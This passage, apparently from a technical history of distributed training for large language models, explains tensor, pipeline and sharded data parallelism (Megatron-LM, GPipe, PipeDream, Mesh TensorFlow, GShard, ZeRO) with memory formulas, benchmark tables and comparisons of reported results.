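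The duplicated steps take little arithmetic but a lot of memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) counts every activation that a layer must keep without checkpointing. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, its formula gives 74 bytes per layer for each token and each unit of width. Splitting the layer over eight GPUs reduces this only to 18 bytes on each GPU, 10 of which belong to the duplicated steps.

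Korthikanti and colleagues removed the duplication by giving each GPU a share of the tokens to normalise. Normalisation and dropout can run halfway through a ring all-reduce, when each GPU has finished its share of the sum but not yet copied it to the others. The change therefore adds no traffic, and it shrinks the activations to about 9 bytes per GPU.

### How well it scaled

Shoeybi and colleagues tested the method by increasing the model size and the number of GPUs together, so that each GPU held roughly a billion parameters. Their 32 servers contained 512 V100s, linked at 300 GB/s inside each server and 100 GB/s between servers.

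| Parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | GPUs for one copy | GPUs for 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 40 | 1,536 | 16 | 1 | 64 |
| 2.5 billion | 54 | 1,920 | 20 | 2 | 128 |
| 4.2 billion | 64 | 2,304 | 24 | 4 | 256 |
| 8.3 billion | 72 | 3,072 | 32 | 8 | 512 |

The last column adds data parallelism. In the largest test, GPUs 1 to 8 held one copy of the model, GPUs 9 to 16 the next, and so on. GPUs 1, 9, 17 and every eighth one after that held the same slice of the weights and averaged their gradients for it. Only this averaging, done once per step, required communication between servers.

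The baseline was the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which ran on one V100 at 39 teraFLOP/s, 30% of the chip's peak. When eight GPUs split one copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model, each ran at 77% of the baseline speed. With 512 GPUs, the system reached 15.1 petaFLOP/s.

Shoeybi and colleagues give the efficiency of the 512-GPU run as 76% in their abstract and introduction but as 74% in their account of the experiment. NVIDIA's project page, *MegatronLM*, also gives both numbers without explaining the difference. The higher number matches the reported speed of 15.1 petaFLOP/s, which is 76% of the 20 petaFLOP/s that 512 GPUs would reach at 39 teraFLOP/s each.

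On eight GPUs, the 8.3-billion-parameter model's efficiency fell from 82% with 16 attention heads to 80% with 24 and 77% with 32. More heads mean more comparisons between tokens and smaller matrices, which GPUs multiply less efficiently.

The main benefit of tensor parallelism was the extra memory, and it was much less effective at speeding up a model that already fitted on one GPU. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 8 sequences, two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, four were 2.34 times as fast and eight were 2.98 times as fast. Perfect scaling would have made eight GPUs eight times as fast, so about 63% of their combined computing power was wasted.

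### Training the 8.3-billion-parameter model

The team trained on 174 GB of text from Wikipedia, news, stories and a public reconstruction of GPT-2's WebText. One epoch, or full pass through the text, took 68,507 iterations. On 512 GPUs, the 8.3-billion-parameter model took 2.10 days per epoch, so all 300,000 iterations took about nine days.

That is slower than the scaling test suggests. Each iteration took 2.65 seconds, which at 6 FLOP per parameter per token works out to 9.9 petaFLOP/s, or 15% of the GPUs' combined peak. If the 15.1 petaFLOP/s figure includes the forward pass that checkpointing repeats, that would explain more than half of the gap.

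The team then tested the models on two benchmarks without further training. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the share of last words the models predicted correctly on LAMBADA.

| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| Previous best | 15.79 | 63.24% |

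The results improved with every increase in size, and the largest model set a record on both tests, though the comparison with earlier work is not exact. NVIDIA's training text included Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's, and this probably helped on WikiText-103. NVIDIA did remove the test articles, and at most 10.8% of the test set's eight-word sequences appeared in the training text. On LAMBADA, the previous best result was GPT-2's, but OpenAI had ruled out very common words as answers and NVIDIA did not.

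### BERT models that got worse with size

Larger models needed more memory and time to train, and they could also perform worse. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Researchers had found that larger versions did better, up to about 340 million parameters. But in *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a version with 1.27 billion parameters that averaged 76.7 on a set of language tests, below both the 334-million-parameter version (85.1) and the 108-million-parameter version (82.1).

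Lan and colleagues responded by having all layers share one set of weights. Their best model had only 235 million parameters and averaged 88.7.

Shoeybi and colleagues traced the failure to the position of layer normalisation. The original BERT normalises after each residual connection, computing LayerNorm(x + Block(x)), so the signal passes through a normalisation step at every block. Normalising the block's input instead gives x + Block(LayerNorm(x)), which leaves a direct path from the first layer to the last. GPT-2 already used this order.

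Megatron-LM compared the two arrangements at 336 million and 752 million parameters. The original arrangement trained well at the smaller size but became unstable at the larger one. The rearranged network trained stably and reached a lower loss. The paper then scaled this version up to 3.9 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China.

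| Parameters | Normalisation after the residual connection (Lan and colleagues) | Normalisation inside it (Shoeybi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 108 million | 68.3% | – |
| about 335 million | 73.8% | 83.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.7% | 87.3% |
| 3.9 billion | – | 89.5% |

The two columns differ in training as well as in the order of operations. Shoeybi and colleagues trained the two smaller models on four times as many examples as Lan and colleagues did, and used more varied text. This probably explains much of the gap at 335 million parameters, but it would not explain why accuracy fell with size in one column and rose in the other. The direct comparison at 752 million parameters suggests that the normalisation caused that difference.

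According to the theoretical analysis in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), normalising after the residual connection makes the gradients near the output layer very large at the start of training, so a normal learning rate makes the network unstable. Engineers had avoided this by starting with a very low learning rate and raising it slowly. With normalisation inside the connection, the gradients start at a reasonable size. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that nearly all large language models now use this order.

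Estimating the computing power a large BERT needed would not have shown this problem. Lan and colleagues had enough chips for the 1.27-billion-parameter model and trained it. From the test scores alone, they could reasonably have concluded that BERT had reached its best size.

### The limit of one server

Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that a model with more than 16 billion parameters would not fit in the memory of one server's sixteen GPUs. Those GPUs had 512 GB in total, or 32 GB per billion parameters for a 16-billion-parameter model. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up half of that, and activations and buffers need much of the rest. The team expected larger models to combine tensor parallelism with a split by layers, and to run across several servers.

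NVIDIA's next generation of servers raised the limit only slightly. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) put the limit at about 20 billion parameters for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, again 32 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters. They wrote that tensor parallelism breaks down beyond one server because the all-reduces have to use the slower links between servers and because splitting the matrices among more GPUs leaves pieces too small to multiply efficiently. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about eleven times the limit for the servers of 2019.

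Engineers in 2026 still follow the same rule. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) recommends keeping tensor parallelism within the fast links, and using it for attention but not for the "experts", small networks that each process only some of the tokens. The fast links now often extend beyond one server. The racks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) connect 72 GPUs at 1.8 TB/s each, compared with 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second) per GPU between racks.

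## GPipe, Mesh TensorFlow and GShard: Google's ways of splitting a model

Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism split a model only across the GPUs in one server. Google had published two other ways of splitting a model in 2018. GPipe gives each chip a group of whole layers, so the chips exchange much less data. Mesh TensorFlow divides the matrices inside the layers, as Megatron-LM does, but lets the programmer choose the division. Google's engineers used it to train T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, in 2019. In 2020 they introduced GShard, which automates most of the splitting, and used it to train a translation model with 600 billion parameters. Only a small part of that model processes any one token, so its size is not directly comparable to GPT-3's.

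### Splitting a model by layers

In pipeline parallelism, each chip's group of layers is called a stage. A chip sends its activations to the next stage and later receives gradients back from it. In NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model, the activations between two layers take 50 MB for a batch of 8 sequences. A chip in the middle of a pipeline would send 50 MB forward and 50 MB back in each step, compared with about 25 GB under tensor parallelism. Even at 6 GB/s between busy servers, sending that 100 MB would take less than 0.02 seconds.

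Each stage needs the output of the one before it, so if the whole batch moves through the stages together, only one chip works at a time and eight chips train no faster than one.

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) removed most of the chips' idle time by splitting each batch into microbatches. The first chip processes microbatch 1 and passes its output to the second chip, then starts microbatch 2 while the second chip works on microbatch 1. After a few turns every chip is busy. The chips finish all the forward passes, run all the backward passes, and add up the gradients. They update the weights once, at the end of the batch, so every microbatch sees the same weights and the number of stages does not affect the result.

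Some idle time remains while the pipeline fills and drains. With eight stages, the third waits two turns for its first microbatch, and five more after its last while the later stages finish their forward passes. The backward pass brings the same seven idle turns in reverse. In general, with p stages and m microbatches, each chip works for m turns in each direction and waits for p − 1. Narayanan and colleagues write the idle time as a fraction of the working time:

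idle fraction = (p − 1) / m

Huang and colleagues divide by the total time instead, which gives (p − 1) / (m + p − 1). For eight stages the two measures come out as follows:

| Microbatches | Idle time relative to working time | Idle share of total time | Best possible speed-up from 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7/8 = 88% | 7/15 = 47% | 4.3 times |
| 32 | 7/32 = 22% | 7/39 = 18% | 6.6 times |

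More microbatches reduce the idle time, but each pipeline then needs more sequences per step. In NVIDIA's largest test, 64 copies of a model shared a batch of 512 sequences, so each copy got 8, enough for at most 8 microbatches. With 8 microbatches, each stage of an eight-stage pipeline would be idle almost half the time.

### GPipe's experiments

Huang and colleagues first measured how large a transformer GPipe could fit on TPU v3 cores, which have 16 GB of memory each. One core held 282 million parameters with ordinary training and 786 million when activations were recomputed. With 128 cores, the limit rose to 83.9 billion parameters in 1,663 layers, almost half the size of GPT-3.

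This was a test of memory, and the team did not train the model to completion. By the 6-FLOP rule, the 64 chips (128 cores) running at 30% of peak speed would have needed about 13 months to train it on the 157 billion tokens that NVIDIA used.

The team then measured speed on a 48-layer transformer. The baseline is two chips processing the batch in one piece, which is about as fast as a single chip. The figures in brackets are predictions from the idle-time formula.

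| Microbatches | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (1.0) | 1.07 (1.0) | 1.3 (1.0) |
| 4 | 1.7 (1.6) | 3.2 (2.3) | 4.8 (2.9) |
| 32 | 1.8 (1.9) | 3.4 (3.7) | 6.3 (6.6) |

With 32 microbatches, the pipeline came within 10% of the formula's prediction. With 4, it did much better than predicted, partly because a chip can use some of the time it spends waiting for gradients to recompute activations, which it has to do anyway.

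Slow links made little difference. On GPUs without NVLink, going from two chips to eight made a 24-layer transformer 3.3 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times for the transformer on TPUs. Uneven layers mattered more. The image network AmoebaNet reached only 3.5 times the baseline speed on eight TPUs, because its layers need different amounts of work and a pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage.

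The largest model that Huang and colleagues trained in full had 6 billion parameters, 128 layers and 16 stages. It translated about 100 languages into English and did better than separate models trained for each language. Its depth, rather than the splitting, made training unstable. After a few thousand steps the model became extremely confident in its predictions, and a single noisy example could then produce gradients large enough to ruin the run. The team stabilized training by initializing the feed-forward layers with smaller weights and capping the size of the logits.

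### PipeDream: keeping the pipeline full

*PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018), from Microsoft Research, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, removes the idle time by starting new batches before the old ones finish. Each chip alternates between a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for an earlier one, so the pipeline stays full after it first fills.

The drawback is that the weights change while a batch is still in the pipeline. In an example with four stages, the first stage runs the forward pass of batch 5 after applying the update from batch 1. By the time the gradients of batch 5 return, that stage has also applied the updates from batches 2, 3 and 4.

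Mixing old activations with new weights gives a wrong gradient. Suppose a stage multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, both equal to 1, and the loss is half the square of the result. The gradient for w₁ is the result times w₂, which is 1. If an update changes w₂ to 0.5 between the forward and backward passes, the correct gradient is 1 for the old weights or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the new ones. The chip multiplies the old result by the new w₂ and gets 0.5, which matches neither. Harlap and colleagues found that models trained this way did not reach the accuracy of data-parallel training.

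Their remedy, weight stashing, keeps a copy of the weights from each forward pass for the matching backward pass. The gradient is then correct for the old weights, but the chip applies it to newer ones. With four stages, the first stage updates with gradients three steps out of date, while the last stage has no delay. Harlap and colleagues still reached their target accuracies, and the usual explanation is that weights change little from one step to the next.

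In a fuller version published in 2019, Narayanan, Harlap and colleagues reported that PipeDream reached a target accuracy up to 5.3 times as fast as data parallelism, and ran 1.7 times as fast as GPipe's method. Much of the gain over data parallelism came from using ordinary cloud servers with slow networks, where data-parallel training of some models spent up to 90% of its time on communication.

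Weight stashing suited models much smaller than GPT-2. An eight-stage pipeline could need eight versions of the weights on a chip, and at 2 bytes per weight, seven extra versions would add 14 bytes to the usual 16 per parameter. Huang and colleagues objected that this kept users from training bigger models. PipeDream's own developers came to agree. Narayanan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training*, proposed two replacements:

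- PipeDream-2BW updates the weights once per batch of several microbatches and keeps only two versions. Every update uses a gradient that is exactly one step old. GPT and BERT models trained this way had similar losses to ordinary training, at up to 3.2 times GPipe's speed.
- PipeDream-Flush lets the pipeline drain before each update, as GPipe does, but alternates forward and backward passes in between. Its idle time is the same as GPipe's. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, a chip stores activations for at most 8 microbatches at once, where GPipe stores them for all 32.

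NVIDIA adopted the second method in 2021, accepting some idle time to keep training mathematically identical. It reduced that time by giving each chip several shorter runs of layers. For example, if one chip holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the next holds 3, 4, 11 and 12, the pipeline fills in half the time and the idle fraction halves, but the chips send twice as many messages.

### Mesh TensorFlow: naming the dimensions

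Mesh TensorFlow, an extension of Google's TensorFlow programming library, can split a single layer that is too large for one chip, which a pipeline cannot do. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) starts from data parallelism, which divides every array that has a batch dimension, copies every other array in full, and adds an all-reduce wherever a calculation sums over the batch. The paper extends this treatment to any dimension the programmer chooses.

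In Mesh TensorFlow, the programmer names each dimension of each array, such as "batch" or "hidden", and arranges the chips in a grid, or mesh, whose dimensions are also named. A list called the layout matches array dimensions to mesh dimensions, for instance "batch" to the rows and "hidden" to the columns. The software divides the arrays accordingly and inserts the all-reduces.

Take a feed-forward block that widens its input from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and narrows it again, working on 4,096 tokens with 16 chips. Three layouts give the same answer at different costs:

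| Layout | Weights on each chip | Numbers each chip all-reduces per step |
|---|---|---|
| "batch" across all 16 chips (data parallelism) | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| "hidden" across all 16 chips (tensor parallelism) | 0.5 million | 8.4 million |
| "batch" across 4 rows, "hidden" across 4 columns | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |

Changing the layout takes a line or two of code, and the description of the network stays the same. But the programmer cannot split two dimensions of the same array along the same dimension of the grid. If two chips each took half the tokens and half the hidden units, neither would compute the other two quarters of the array.

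In Mesh TensorFlow, Shazeer and colleagues split the transformer's vocabulary, feed-forward width and attention heads. Almost a year later, Shoeybi and colleagues split the same three dimensions by hand for Megatron-LM, and credited Mesh TensorFlow with similar ideas. The all-reduces that these splits require were less of a bottleneck on Google's hardware, because a TPU pod has no slow network between groups of eight or sixteen chips.

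The largest language model trained this way had 4.9 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-2, and Google published it a few months before GPT-2 appeared. Training took 13 hours on 512 cores of the older TPU v2 and ran at over 50% of peak speed, compared with 30% for a single V100 in NVIDIA's tests. The model's unusual shape helped, because its feed-forward blocks were 256 times as wide as the rest of the network, compared with four times in GPT-2, and multiplying very large matrices uses more of a chip's capacity.

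Doubling the model from 2.5 to 4.9 billion parameters improved its perplexity on a billion-word benchmark only from 24.1 to 24.0. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the largest model had overfitted, meaning that it had started to memorise its training text. That model was bigger than GPT-2, and the benchmark probably had too little text to train it well.

### T5: 11 billion parameters

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) filtered web pages down to about 750 GB of English text and trained T5 on roughly a trillion tokens, over six times as many as NVIDIA used for its 8.3-billion-parameter model. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. It was trained mainly to fill in missing stretches of text, and then to translate, summarise and answer questions.

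The T5 team used Mesh TensorFlow to combine data and tensor parallelism on sections of TPU pods. It also shaped the model to suit TPUs, which are most efficient at large matrix multiplications. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions have the same depth, and both have a width of 1,024. Most of the larger model's extra parameters come from feed-forward blocks four times as wide, at 65,536.

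T5 took less computation to train than its parameter count suggests, because half of the network (the encoder) reads the input and the other half (the decoder) writes the output, so each token passes through only about half the parameters. Allowing for this, training took about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, which a full pod of 1,024 TPU v3 chips running at 30% of peak would complete in about eleven days.

The 11-billion-parameter model set records on 18 of 24 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tests, it scored 88.9, compared with 84.6 for the previous best system and the human score of 89.8. Raffel and colleagues thought the increase from 3 to 11 billion parameters contributed most to those results, though they also showed that their choice of training task helped at a fixed size and budget.

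### GShard: letting the compiler split the model

Programmers still had to rewrite a model in Mesh TensorFlow's own language. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that removed most of that work. The programmer writes the model as if for one chip with unlimited memory, then marks a few important arrays with instructions such as "copy to every chip" or "split along this dimension". The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chips, works outwards from the marked arrays, choosing matching splits for connected arrays where it can and adding communication between chips where it can't.

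The compiler also produces one program that every chip runs. Earlier tools generated a separate program for each chip, so compiling for thousands of chips could take impractically long.

Google tested GShard on a type of sparse model called a mixture of experts. In every other layer, Lepikhin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward block with as many as 2,048 blocks of the same shape, called experts, and spread them over the chips. A small network called the gate scores the experts for each token and sends the token to at most two of them.

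Without constraints, a gate tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, which become overloaded while the others sit idle and learn little. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore capped the number of tokens each expert can process and added a loss term that penalises uneven use of the experts. If both of a token's chosen experts are full, the token skips the block and continues through the residual connection. Sending tokens to experts and back took 16% of the time in these layers with 128 experts, and 36% with 2,048.

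The task was again translation from 100 languages into English. The table gives the compute used, in TPU v3 core-years (one core running for a year), and the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Model | Parameters | Days of training | Core-years | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 96 layers, trained with GPipe | 2.3 billion | 42 | 235 | 36.9 |
| Sparse, 128 experts, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 5.4 | 1.9 | 36.7 |
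| Sparse, 512 experts, 36 layers | 150 billion | 11.0 | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Sparse, 2,048 experts, 12 layers | 200 billion | 1.4 | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| Sparse, 2,048 experts, 36 layers | 600 billion | 4.0 | 22.4 | 44.3 |

The 600-billion-parameter model scored much higher than the dense one and used a tenth of the chip time. Sparsity probably explains only part of the difference in chip time. By the 6-FLOP rule, the dense model needed about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP to train on its 1.2 trillion tokens, only 4% of what its 2,048 cores could have done at peak speed in six weeks. A better-tuned dense run would have used less chip time.

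The team also tried a sparse model with a trillion parameters. It ran into numerical instability, and the team left its results out.

### Why sparse parameter counts mislead

A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token. In the 600-billion-parameter translation model, each token passes through at most two experts in each of 18 layers. Each expert holds about 16 million parameters, so a token uses at most about 600 million expert parameters, or roughly a billion including the layers that all tokens share. GPT-3 therefore does well over a hundred times as much arithmetic per token.

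GPT-3 also took more computation to train than the sparse model. The sparse model trained for four days on 1,024 chips, which could have done at most 4.4 × 10²² FLOP in that time. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times that limit.

A sparse model with more parameters does not always translate better. The 150-billion-parameter model outperformed the 200-billion one, which had more experts but a third of the layers, and the 12.5-billion sparse model only matched the 2.3-billion dense one. Lepikhin and colleagues cautioned that parameter count does not always measure what a model can do.

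### Simplicity against generality

Shoeybi and colleagues objected to the rewriting that Google's tools required, and to the fact that the compilers and frameworks behind GPipe and Mesh TensorFlow were still under development. An outside survey, *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020), gave the second objection some support. It noted that few examples of GPipe existed and that it was unclear whether GPipe worked with TensorFlow's newer mode of running programs step by step. GPipe's method was easy to separate from Google's software, and *torchgpipe* (2020) provided a ready-made version for PyTorch.

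Google's researchers wanted tools that would work for models other than the standard transformer. GPipe could split any network made of a sequence of layers, including image networks, as long as each layer fitted on one chip. Lepikhin and colleagues argued that splitting a model by hand ties it to its communication code, so a researcher who changes the network must also change how the chips exchange data. But they agreed with NVIDIA that moving a model into a special framework took too much engineering work, and named GPipe and Mesh TensorFlow as examples.

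NVIDIA's approach was enough for dense transformers, because engineers had to work out the split only once. Mixtures of experts needed a new split, and GShard's flexibility was useful there. The complaint about unfinished compilers also soon became outdated. *GSPMD* (Xu, Lee et al., 2021), the successor to GShard, reported 50 to 62% of peak speed on up to 2,048 TPU v3 cores, for models of up to a trillion parameters.

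Current systems use parts of both. NVIDIA's 2021 version of Megatron-LM used tensor parallelism inside each server, pipelines between servers, and data parallelism on top. It reached 52% of peak speed on 3,072 A100 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model, though a poor combination of the methods could halve the speed. Narayanan's later lecture, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*, describes the same combination for Nemotron-4, a dense model with 340 billion parameters. It used tensor parallelism over 8 GPUs, 12 pipeline stages and 64 data-parallel copies, for a total of 6,144 GPUs. Google kept using annotations and a compiler, including in its newer programming library, JAX. With either approach, engineers still decide most of the split themselves, and Narayanan lists automating that decision as an open question.

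## ZeRO and Turing-NLG: removing duplicate copies from memory

Tensor and pipeline parallelism fit a large model in memory by dividing the network. Microsoft's ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, uses data parallelism but removes the duplicate copies it keeps in memory. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter language model trained with ZeRO, and released the ZeRO code in a free library called DeepSpeed.

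In data-parallel training, a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter needs 160 GB on each worker, five times the memory of the larger V100. Together, 64 workers use 10.2 TB to store 160 GB of distinct data.

Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that a worker needs the optimizer state only at the end of a step, and a layer's weights only while it computes that layer, so no worker has to store all of this data permanently.

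The method uses the two halves of an all-reduce separately. After the first half, the reduce-scatter, each worker has the total for one share of the gradients. In the second half, the all-gather, the workers pass these shares to one another. Each half generates 20 GB of traffic per worker in the example, so an ordinary training step generates 40 GB per worker.

### The three stages

Stage 1 divides the optimizer state, including the 4-byte copy of the weights, which together take up 12 of the 16 bytes. After the reduce-scatter, each worker has the total gradients for its share of the weights, 156 million of them in the example, and updates only those. The all-gather then passes round the new weights instead of the gradients, so the traffic stays at 40 GB. With P billion parameters and N workers, each worker stores, in GB,

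4P + 12P / N

In the example this is 40 + 1.9, or 41.9 GB, still too much for a V100.

Stage 2 also divides the gradients. In stage 1, each worker keeps its gradients for the whole model until the backward pass ends. In stage 2, the workers add up each layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass produces them. Only the worker responsible for those weights keeps the total, and the others free the memory. The same gradients travel as before, only earlier, so the traffic does not change. Each worker stores

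2P + 14P / N

or 22.2 GB in the example, which fits on a 32 GB V100.

Stage 3 also divides the 2-byte weights that the worker computes with. Just before a layer runs, the workers gather its weights from one another, and they discard them as soon as the layer finishes. The backward pass needs the same weights in reverse order, so the workers gather them a second time. Two gathers and one reduce-scatter make 60 GB of traffic, half as much again as ordinary data parallelism. Each worker stores

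16P / N

or 2.5 GB in the example. If the model has 50 layers, the weights of the layer in progress add 0.4 GB.

| Method | Memory per worker (GB) | 10 billion parameters, 64 workers | Traffic per worker per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16P | 160 GB | 40 GB |
| Stage 1 | 4P + 12P / N | 41.9 GB | 40 GB |
| Stage 2 | 2P + 14P / N | 22.2 GB | 40 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16P / N | 2.5 GB | 60 GB |

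In stages 1 and 2, adding workers increases the maximum model size only up to a point, because each worker still stores some numbers for every parameter. With 32 GB GPUs, the limit is 8 billion parameters in stage 1 and 16 billion in stage 2, however many workers are used. In stage 3, the maximum model size grows in proportion to the number of workers. The formulas leave out activations and buffers, so the practical limits are lower.

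### What Microsoft had built by 2019

When the paper appeared in October 2019, the team had built only stage 1, as a wrapper around PyTorch's optimizers that required users to change just a few lines of code. This version ran a full all-reduce on the gradients and then gathered the new weights, so it sent as much data as stage 3 would. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that the extra communication did little harm when each GPU had a moderately large batch.

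On 32 V100s with data parallelism alone, ZeRO raised the size of the largest trainable model from 1.2 billion to 5.9 billion parameters. For larger models, the ZeRO paper combines ZeRO with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and compares the result with Megatron-LM alone on 384 to 400 V100s. Each cell gives the figure for Megatron-LM alone, then the figure with ZeRO.

| Parameters | GPUs for one copy | TeraFLOP/s per GPU |
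|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 → 4 | 23 → 38 |
| 20 billion | 16 → 4 | 9 → 27 |
| 40 billion | 32 → 8 | 4.9 → 29 |
| 60 billion | 64 → 16 | 6.3 → 20 |
| 80 billion | 80 → 16 | 4.0 → 17 |
| 100 billion | 80 → 16 | 2.5 → 7 |

ZeRO made training faster mainly because each copy of the model needed fewer GPUs. The GPUs then exchanged less data inside each layer, multiplied larger matrices and had room for larger batches. At 40 billion parameters, the system processed 5.9 times as many sequences per second. For the 20-billion-parameter model, 128 GPUs with ZeRO were slightly faster than 400 without it.

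The comparison somewhat overstates ZeRO's advantage. NVIDIA had reported about 29 teraFLOP/s per GPU for its own 8.3-billion-parameter model, while Microsoft measured 23 for Megatron-LM at nearly the same size. Against NVIDIA's figure, ZeRO's gain at 8 billion parameters would be about 1.3-fold instead of 1.6-fold. From 40 billion parameters upwards, Megatron-LM also had to spread each copy of the model over several servers. NVIDIA's engineers expected to add a split by layers at that size, but Microsoft did not test Megatron-LM with one.

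### Stage 2 and the 100-billion-parameter tests

By May 2020 Rajbhandari and colleagues had built stage 2 and also reduced the memory used by activations. With tensor parallelism and checkpointing, every GPU in a group stores a full copy of each layer's input. The team had each GPU keep only part of the input, and the group gathers the parts when the backward pass reaches the layer. Gathering them adds less than 10% to the tensor-parallel traffic. The team also reserved contiguous blocks of memory for the stored activations and gradients to prevent fragmentation.

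To separate the effects, they measured the largest model that would run with 16 GPUs per copy and a fixed batch:

| Methods in use | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 40 billion parameters |
| Stage 1, divided activations | 60 billion |
| Stage 2, divided activations | 140 billion |
| Stage 2, divided activations moved to the CPU's memory | 150 billion |

On 400 V100s, models of 8 to 100 billion parameters ran at an average of 15 petaFLOP/s. The 100-billion-parameter model reached 38 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about ten times the speed of Megatron-LM alone. With a smaller batch, the system could run 170 billion parameters. Data parallelism without splitting the network could now train models of up to 13 billion parameters, more than T5 had.

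In a test with a 60-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the training speed. Each worker held a smaller share of the gradients and optimizer state, which left memory for a larger batch, and larger batches use a GPU more efficiently. With 64 GPUs, each copy of the model processed 16 sequences at a time; with 400 GPUs, each processed 64. The total batch grew from 64 to 1,600 sequences, so the gain can continue only until the batch passes its critical size. Rajbhandari and colleagues believed that models this large were still well short of it.

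These were speed tests, and the team did not train the largest models to completion. By the 6-FLOP rule, training the 100-billion-parameter model on the 157 billion tokens that NVIDIA used would have taken the 400 GPUs about ten weeks.

### The trillion-parameter projection

The goal in the paper's title was to train models with a trillion parameters, but stage 3 was still only a plan in both the 2019 and 2020 versions. The projection was based on memory requirements. A trillion parameters need 16 TB, or 15.6 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs.

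Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take more than a year to train on 1,024 V100s. NVIDIA had trained the large version of BERT on the same number of V100s in 67 minutes. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much computation for each example, so training on the same number of examples would take about 140 days, and they expected such a model to need more text. Training it in a reasonable time, they wrote, would require a machine capable of an exaFLOP/s, a thousand petaFLOP/s.

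Stage 3 reached users in March 2021. DeepSpeed (2021) reported running a trillion-parameter model on 512 V100s at 49 teraFLOP/s each, or 25 petaFLOP/s in total. The GPUs had 16.4 TB of memory in total, barely enough for the 16 TB of data structures needed for training, so the software moved some of the data to the servers' much larger CPU memory. This confirmed the claim about memory. The time estimate was also about right, since training on 157 billion tokens at that speed would take about 14 months.

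### Turing-NLG

Turing-NLG had 78 layers, a width of 4,256 and 28 attention heads. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020), the team used the same type of text as NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model and copied its training settings, including 300,000 steps and batches of 512 sequences, so that the two models would be comparable.

Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters and needed 272 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. Stage 1 of ZeRO alone would have left more than 68 GB on each GPU. The team therefore combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM, splitting each copy of the model across four V100s and running 64 copies. Without ZeRO, each copy would have needed 16 V100s.

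| | Megatron-LM alone | With ZeRO stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for one copy of the model | 16 | 4 |
| Parameters on each GPU | 1.06 billion | 4.25 billion |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state on each GPU | 17 GB | 17.8 GB |
| Copies of the model | 64 | 64 |
| Total GPUs for a batch of 512 sequences | 1,024 | 256 |

The fourfold reduction was possible because 64 copies shared the optimizer state. By the formulas above, each GPU could then hold four times as many parameters in almost the same memory.

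Microsoft reported that this cut the training time to a third, and its *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* (2020) describes the same gain as three times the throughput. That figure cannot come from training this exact network both ways, because Megatron-LM gives each GPU the same number of attention heads and 28 heads cannot be divided evenly among 16 GPUs. Microsoft must have measured a similar network or estimated the baseline, but neither announcement explains which.

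Microsoft's accounts also differ on which version of ZeRO it used. The February 2020 announcement names stage 1, the only stage DeepSpeed then included. The May version of the paper says the team trained the model from start to finish with the newer system that includes stage 2, at 41.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The February account is probably right, since stage 1 alone saves enough memory to explain the four-way split. If each of the 256 GPUs did sustain the speed given in the paper, the run took about two and a half weeks.

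Turing-NLG reached a perplexity of 10.21 on WikiText-103, compared with 10.81 for NVIDIA's model, which had half as many parameters and trained on twice as many GPUs. Microsoft called Turing-NLG the largest language model anyone had published.

### Slow networks and waiting chips

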